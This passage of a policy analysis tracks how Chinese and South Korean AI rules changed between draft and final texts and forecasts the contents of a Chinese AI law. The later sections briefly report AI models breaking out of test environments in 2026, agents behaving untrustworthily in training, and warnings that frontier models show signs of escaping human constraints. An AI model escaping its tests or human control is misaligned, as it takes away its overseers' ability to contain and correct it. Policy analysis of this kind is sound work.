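- **Clarified:** outside service centres may carry out the second, expert review of high-risk projects as well as the first review (Article 11).
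- **Added:** the same centre may not do both reviews of one project (Article 11).

The ministries also kept the three categories of project that need expert review and did not add dangerous capabilities to the list during seven months of revision.

### Human-like AI services: narrower, but stricter for children

The Cyberspace Administration released draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. Their original scope, as quoted by Chambers, covered products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and "engage in emotional interactions with the public". The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

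| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI with emotional interaction | Only continuous emotional interaction; tutoring and productivity tools excluded (Art. 2) | Scope narrowed |
| Users at risk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | Provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) | Softened |
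| Protection mode for minors | One mode | Several modes by age; parental consent under 14 (Art. 14) | Tightened |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Banned (Art. 14) | Added |
| Content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour | No specific ban | Banned (Art. 8) | Added |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Required | Required | Kept |

AI Safety in China concludes that the final version removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The clearest example is human takeover. A service with ten million users might need thousands of trained staff on call at all hours to provide it, while an automatic message to an emergency contact costs almost nothing.

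This change suggests a problem with the proposals to require human takeover in a general AI law. Human takeover is practical for power-grid controllers, because there are few such systems and each has an operator, but not for every conversation or agent task. If legislators write a single rule for both, companies will probably ask for the same concession.

Even the softer rules disrupted some products. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features pending further review. The suspensions probably made it easier for companies to argue that such rules hold back products.

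### A standard that lost its hardest number

Drafts of technical standards can change just as much. In April 2025, China finalised a package of generative AI standards, including one on data annotation that sets rules for the examples people prepare to fine-tune a model. The draft required 30 per cent of these examples to be security-related. The final version requires 3 per cent but adds a minimum of 200 examples for each risk, according to AI Safety in China.

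For a company with 100,000 examples, the lower required share alone would have cut the number of security examples from 30,000 to 3,000. If the new minimum applies to all 31 listed risks, the company needs 6,200, a cut of about four fifths. The final standards also added multilingual testing for services in several languages and equivalent protection for models that run on users' own devices.

The 2024 technical document included a passage on the dangers of frontier AI, but it was removed before the draft standard was published and was not restored after public comment. Comparing only the draft and final standards would therefore miss the most important deletion.

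Drafts seem to change less when more agencies are involved from the start. The Cyberspace Administration released the generative AI and human-like AI drafts alone, and other agencies joined it in issuing the final versions. In 2023, these included ministries that promote industry and science. The ethics draft already involved eleven bodies, and it changed least. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because ministries that draft together settle their disagreements before the public sees the text.

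### South Korea's decree

Lee writes that the Korean ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline and released the first draft of the enforcement decree on 8 September. It published a revised draft on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. The final decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP survived every stage. In a summary of the November version, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* cites both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 as reference points, so the ministry knowingly chose the higher one. The other parts moved more:

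| Subject | 2025 drafts | Rules from January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Kept |
| Further conditions for safety duties | September: left to a ministerial notice | In the decree: most advanced technology and serious, widespread risk | Fixed in a higher-ranking text |
| Foreign company below the size limits | November: needs a representative if officials request data after an incident | Needs one only after a fine for ignoring an order | Softened |
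| Grace period | September: a possibility; November: at least a year without fines | At least a year, with few investigations as well as few fines | Softened |
| Timing and method of safety submissions | Separate draft notice | Notice still in draft in August 2026 | Postponed |

The change to the rule on representatives weakens supervision of foreign developers. Under the November draft, a small foreign laboratory whose model caused an incident in Korea would have needed a local representative as soon as the ministry asked for data, long before any fine.

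Companies had asked for more relief than they got. At least one legislator proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, and a December 2025 survey by the industry group Startup Alliance found that 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready, according to Lee. The ministry offered the grace period instead of a delay. South Korea's human rights commission, by contrast, complained that the decree's vagueness would create loopholes.

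The National Assembly has amended the Act once, on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. That amendment mainly promoted AI, through measures such as research institutes and public procurement, and did not change the frontier duties. More than ten further amendment bills were pending in 2026, including the June bill on AI agents and the August bill that would let the state designate dangerous models. Neither of these two appears to have passed by early December, and the ministry's review group is leaning towards minimal regulation of general-purpose AI. Korea's frontier duties therefore look more likely to stay as they are for another year than to expand.

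### How China makes a statute

A Chinese statute goes through more stages than a ministry's measures, and outsiders see little of the early ones.

1. **Planning.** The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws between the congress's annual meetings, publishes five-year and annual plans. The State Council publishes its own annual plan. Bills ready for debate stand in a different category from projects that still need research.
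2. **Drafting.** One or more ministries usually write the text. The Ministry of Justice reviews it and settles disputes between departments, sometimes with a round of public comment, and the State Council approves it.
3. **First reading.** The State Council submits the bill and an official explains it. Justice minister He Rong did this for the revised Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026, as Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议在京举行* (2026) records. The legislature then normally publishes the text for about 30 days of comment.
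4. **Second and third readings.** The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee presents revised versions. Members usually vote after the third reading, though they can vote after two if they broadly agree, and after one on a narrow or simple bill.

China's legislature can pass a law quickly. Legislators first read a bill against cross-border corruption on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that they adopted it on 6 November, 73 days later and at the next session. China's anti-corruption commission had submitted the bill, and few companies had reason to oppose it.

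The three statutes on which China's AI rules rest took much longer, and all had three readings:

| Law | First reading | Adoption | Interval | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2015 | 7 November 2016 | 16½ months | 1 June 2017 |
| Data Security Law | June 2020 | 10 June 2021 | 11½ months | 1 September 2021 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | October 2020 | 20 August 2021 | 10 months | 1 November 2021 |

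The average interval is:

(16.5 + 11.5 + 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 12.7 months

If an AI bill had its first reading in April 2027 and followed the same range, it would be adopted between February and September 2028 and take effect between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Three laws are a small sample, but they are the closest precedents in subject and in the number of companies affected.

Legislators also added duties to these statutes between readings. The Data Security Law got stricter protection for "core" national data at its third reading. In the Personal Information Protection Law, legislators added special duties for the largest platforms at the second reading and a right to transfer data between services at the third. They also added the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law during review. They first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, as Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, and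 the new AI provisions appeared in the version for the October session, according to CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

Ministry measures have tended to soften after publication, while these statutes tended to become more detailed and in places stricter. This is probably because ministries and companies have already bargained over a bill before its first reading, and because legislators can add a principle without having to run the system that enforces it. Developers therefore can't assume that every change after the first official draft of an AI law will be a concession.

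### The official AI law since 2023

The State Council announced in June 2023, and again in 2024, that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the legislature. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) took this to mean that the government would submit the draft in 2024, but the government did not. The State Council had listed the draft only as preparatory, a category that carries no firm date.

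In 2025 the State Council's plan dropped the named draft law and referred instead to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Geopolitechs reported that Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts, pointed out the change in Legal Daily. Zhang argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalled, and that the government would add AI provisions to other laws, issue small targeted rules and work towards comprehensive legislation later. Evidence since then partly supports this, as the revised Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the legislature in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

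Official language became more urgent in 2026, in steps:

- In March, the legislature's work report promised further research on AI legislation, according to China Daily. The justice minister promised to speed up that research, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported.
- On 11 May, the State Council's plan called for faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) notes that it also covers laws on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains.
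- On 31 July, Jiang Yi of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it would speed up the "AI law" by name, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the same agency promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

The legislature's own plan is more cautious than these promises. Under the plan, the responsible bodies are to research and draft AI legislation, and the legislature will schedule a debate "as circumstances permit", as quoted by Legal Daily. Projects in this group are the furthest from a vote. The planning agency can press for a law and help write it, but it does not control the legislature's agenda.

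No official draft of China's AI law had appeared by early December 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists bills for the November session on water, Antarctica and other subjects, but none on AI regulation. The only AI item was the agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which legislators ratified. Changhao of the NPC Observer newsletter had earlier found no meaningful update on the AI law in the legislature's committee reports for 2025 (*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

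China's AI law has already waited unusually long for a first reading. It was announced 42 months ago and still has not had one, whereas the data security and personal information laws had theirs 21 and 25 months after the legislature put them in its five-year plan in September 2018.

Nobody with authority over the bill has given a date for a draft, a first reading or adoption. The closest thing to a timetable is Zhi Zhenfeng's list of priorities for the next three to five years in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), with a comprehensive law to follow "once the necessary conditions are in place". A unified law could therefore wait until about 2030, though the November promise suggests the government wants it sooner.

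### Local regulations as trials

Chinese provinces and large cities can pass their own regulations within national law, and the central government often watches the results before it legislates. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, describes a second and larger wave:

| Stage in mid-October 2026 | Places |
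|---|---|
| Public comment finished, first reading expected soon | Hangzhou, Guangdong province |
| At first reading | Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen |
| Third reading expected soon | Guangzhou |

All of these texts are called regulations for promoting AI or its industry, but they share a set of controls that the legal scholar Wen Yuheng sees as a useful reference for national legislation. The texts bring together existing national duties, including model security assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. They also grade AI by risk, so that high-risk applications need an advance assessment and a warning system, while others rely mostly on disclosure and later checks.

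Several drafts include measures that national rules barely cover. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would allow regulatory sandboxes, where uncertain technologies can be tried within set limits. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain to the people affected how algorithmic decisions are made in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's draft also has a chapter on open source, with rules on both compliance and incentives.

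The local drafts are disappointing as trials of frontier safety rules. Liaowang mentions recent cases of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training and presents explainable algorithms as part of the response. But knowing why a bank refused a loan does not show whether an agent will escape a test environment. None of the provisions in the article applies specifically to the most capable models, requires testing for weapons or cyberattack risks, or protects model weights.

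Some of these duties are also too broad for a city to regulate. Officials and experts told the magazine that national law must settle liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross regional borders. A frontier model trained in one province, hosted in another and used nationwide poses such a problem. The local laws will give Beijing good evidence on sandboxes and risk grading, but almost none on how to supervise a frontier laboratory.

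### Pressure for stricter duties

The break-ins by American developers' models during tests in 2026 gave Chinese officials concrete reasons to act. In July, Jiang called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). These measures are more specific than a general promise of safety, and a statute could impose them as duties.

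In November 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, also published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is not a policy decision, but officials read the journal for signs of what the leadership will accept, so its publication makes it safer for a ministry to propose duties concerning loss of control.

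Talks with the United States could have a more practical effect. ifeng reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing can share only the incidents it knows about, so for the channel to work, it will need Chinese laboratories to report a model's escape even when existing cybersecurity thresholds do not require it.

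### Pressure for lighter duties

Competition, however, gives governments a reason not to require permits. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by AI Safety in China, identifies this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since 2023. The wording is cautious and the Chinese term ambiguous, but a government that wants its companies to build such systems is unlikely to make them wait for a permit before each project.

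Open-weight models have become a national success that officials like to cite. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to research reported by ifeng. Jiang cited a total of more than 10 billion downloads at the briefing where he promised to speed up the law. A rule that seriously delayed releases would threaten this lead, and the planning agency would have to defend it.

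To limit compliance costs, Wang also promised transition periods, guidance, sandboxes for particular industries and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Like South Korea's grace period, these measures would lighten or delay duties without abandoning them. They suggest that the planning agency already expects companies to object.

Incidents and diplomacy push lawmakers towards reporting, monitoring and emergency controls, which place little burden on a large developer. Competition and the open-weight strategy discourage them most from requiring permits, imposing long waits before release and holding developers liable for what others do with a downloaded model. A law could address both sets of concerns by requiring developers to monitor for dangers and report them, while leaving them free to train and publish most models.

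### What is likely to survive

The forecasts below are inferences from these drafts, precedents and pressures, and the percentages are rough judgements. The forecasts assume that China eventually adopts a general AI law. There is about a 60 per cent chance of an official draft by the end of 2027 and about a 40 per cent chance of adoption by the end of 2028.

| Provision in the Chinese law | Chance of inclusion | Confidence in the estimate |
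|---|---|---|
| Support for industry, with supervision graded by risk | 95% | High |
| Filing and security assessment for public services | 85% | High |
| Duty to report serious AI incidents | 75% | Medium |
| General duty to keep AI under human control | 70% | Medium |
| Partial relief from liability for open-source developers | 65% | Medium |
| Extra duties for the most capable models, with the threshold left to later rules | 50% | Low |
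| Safety duties for models used only inside a company | 30% | Low |
| Complete exemption for free, open-weight models | 15% | Medium |
| Permit before development begins | 10% | Medium |
| Compute threshold written into the statute | 10% | Medium |

The filing system is the requirement most likely to be kept because it has survived every revision since 2023, officials already run it, and even scholars who oppose an early general law want to raise its legal rank. Incident reporting has the strongest new support. It will probably start as a short duty to report "promptly", with later measures setting the deadlines in hours and the severity levels.

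The statute will probably include human control as a principle. Judging by the history of the human-like AI rules, legislators will probably avoid a specific duty of human takeover, except perhaps for infrastructure and other systems with a clear operator. Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are more likely to come through standards than through the statute. Even the standards may omit them, since those subjects were deleted from the 2025 standard, although the 2026 incidents have made a reversal more likely.

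The separate tier for frontier models is the hardest provision to predict. Chinese drafters have left it out of every binding AI measure so far, and Vietnam's legislators removed one from their bill within two months. But China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law both gained stricter rules for the most important data and the largest companies during their readings. If the first official draft contains no such tier, the second reading will be the best opportunity to add one.

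South Korea's 10^26 threshold and duty to submit safety results are very likely to last through 2027 (about 85 per cent, medium confidence). The 24-hour deadline in the draft safety notice is less likely to survive unchanged because, like the Chinese duties that regulators softened, it is precise and hard to meet while a company is still working out what happened. The ministry is more likely than not to relax the deadline or limit it to the most serious incidents (about 60 per cent, low confidence).
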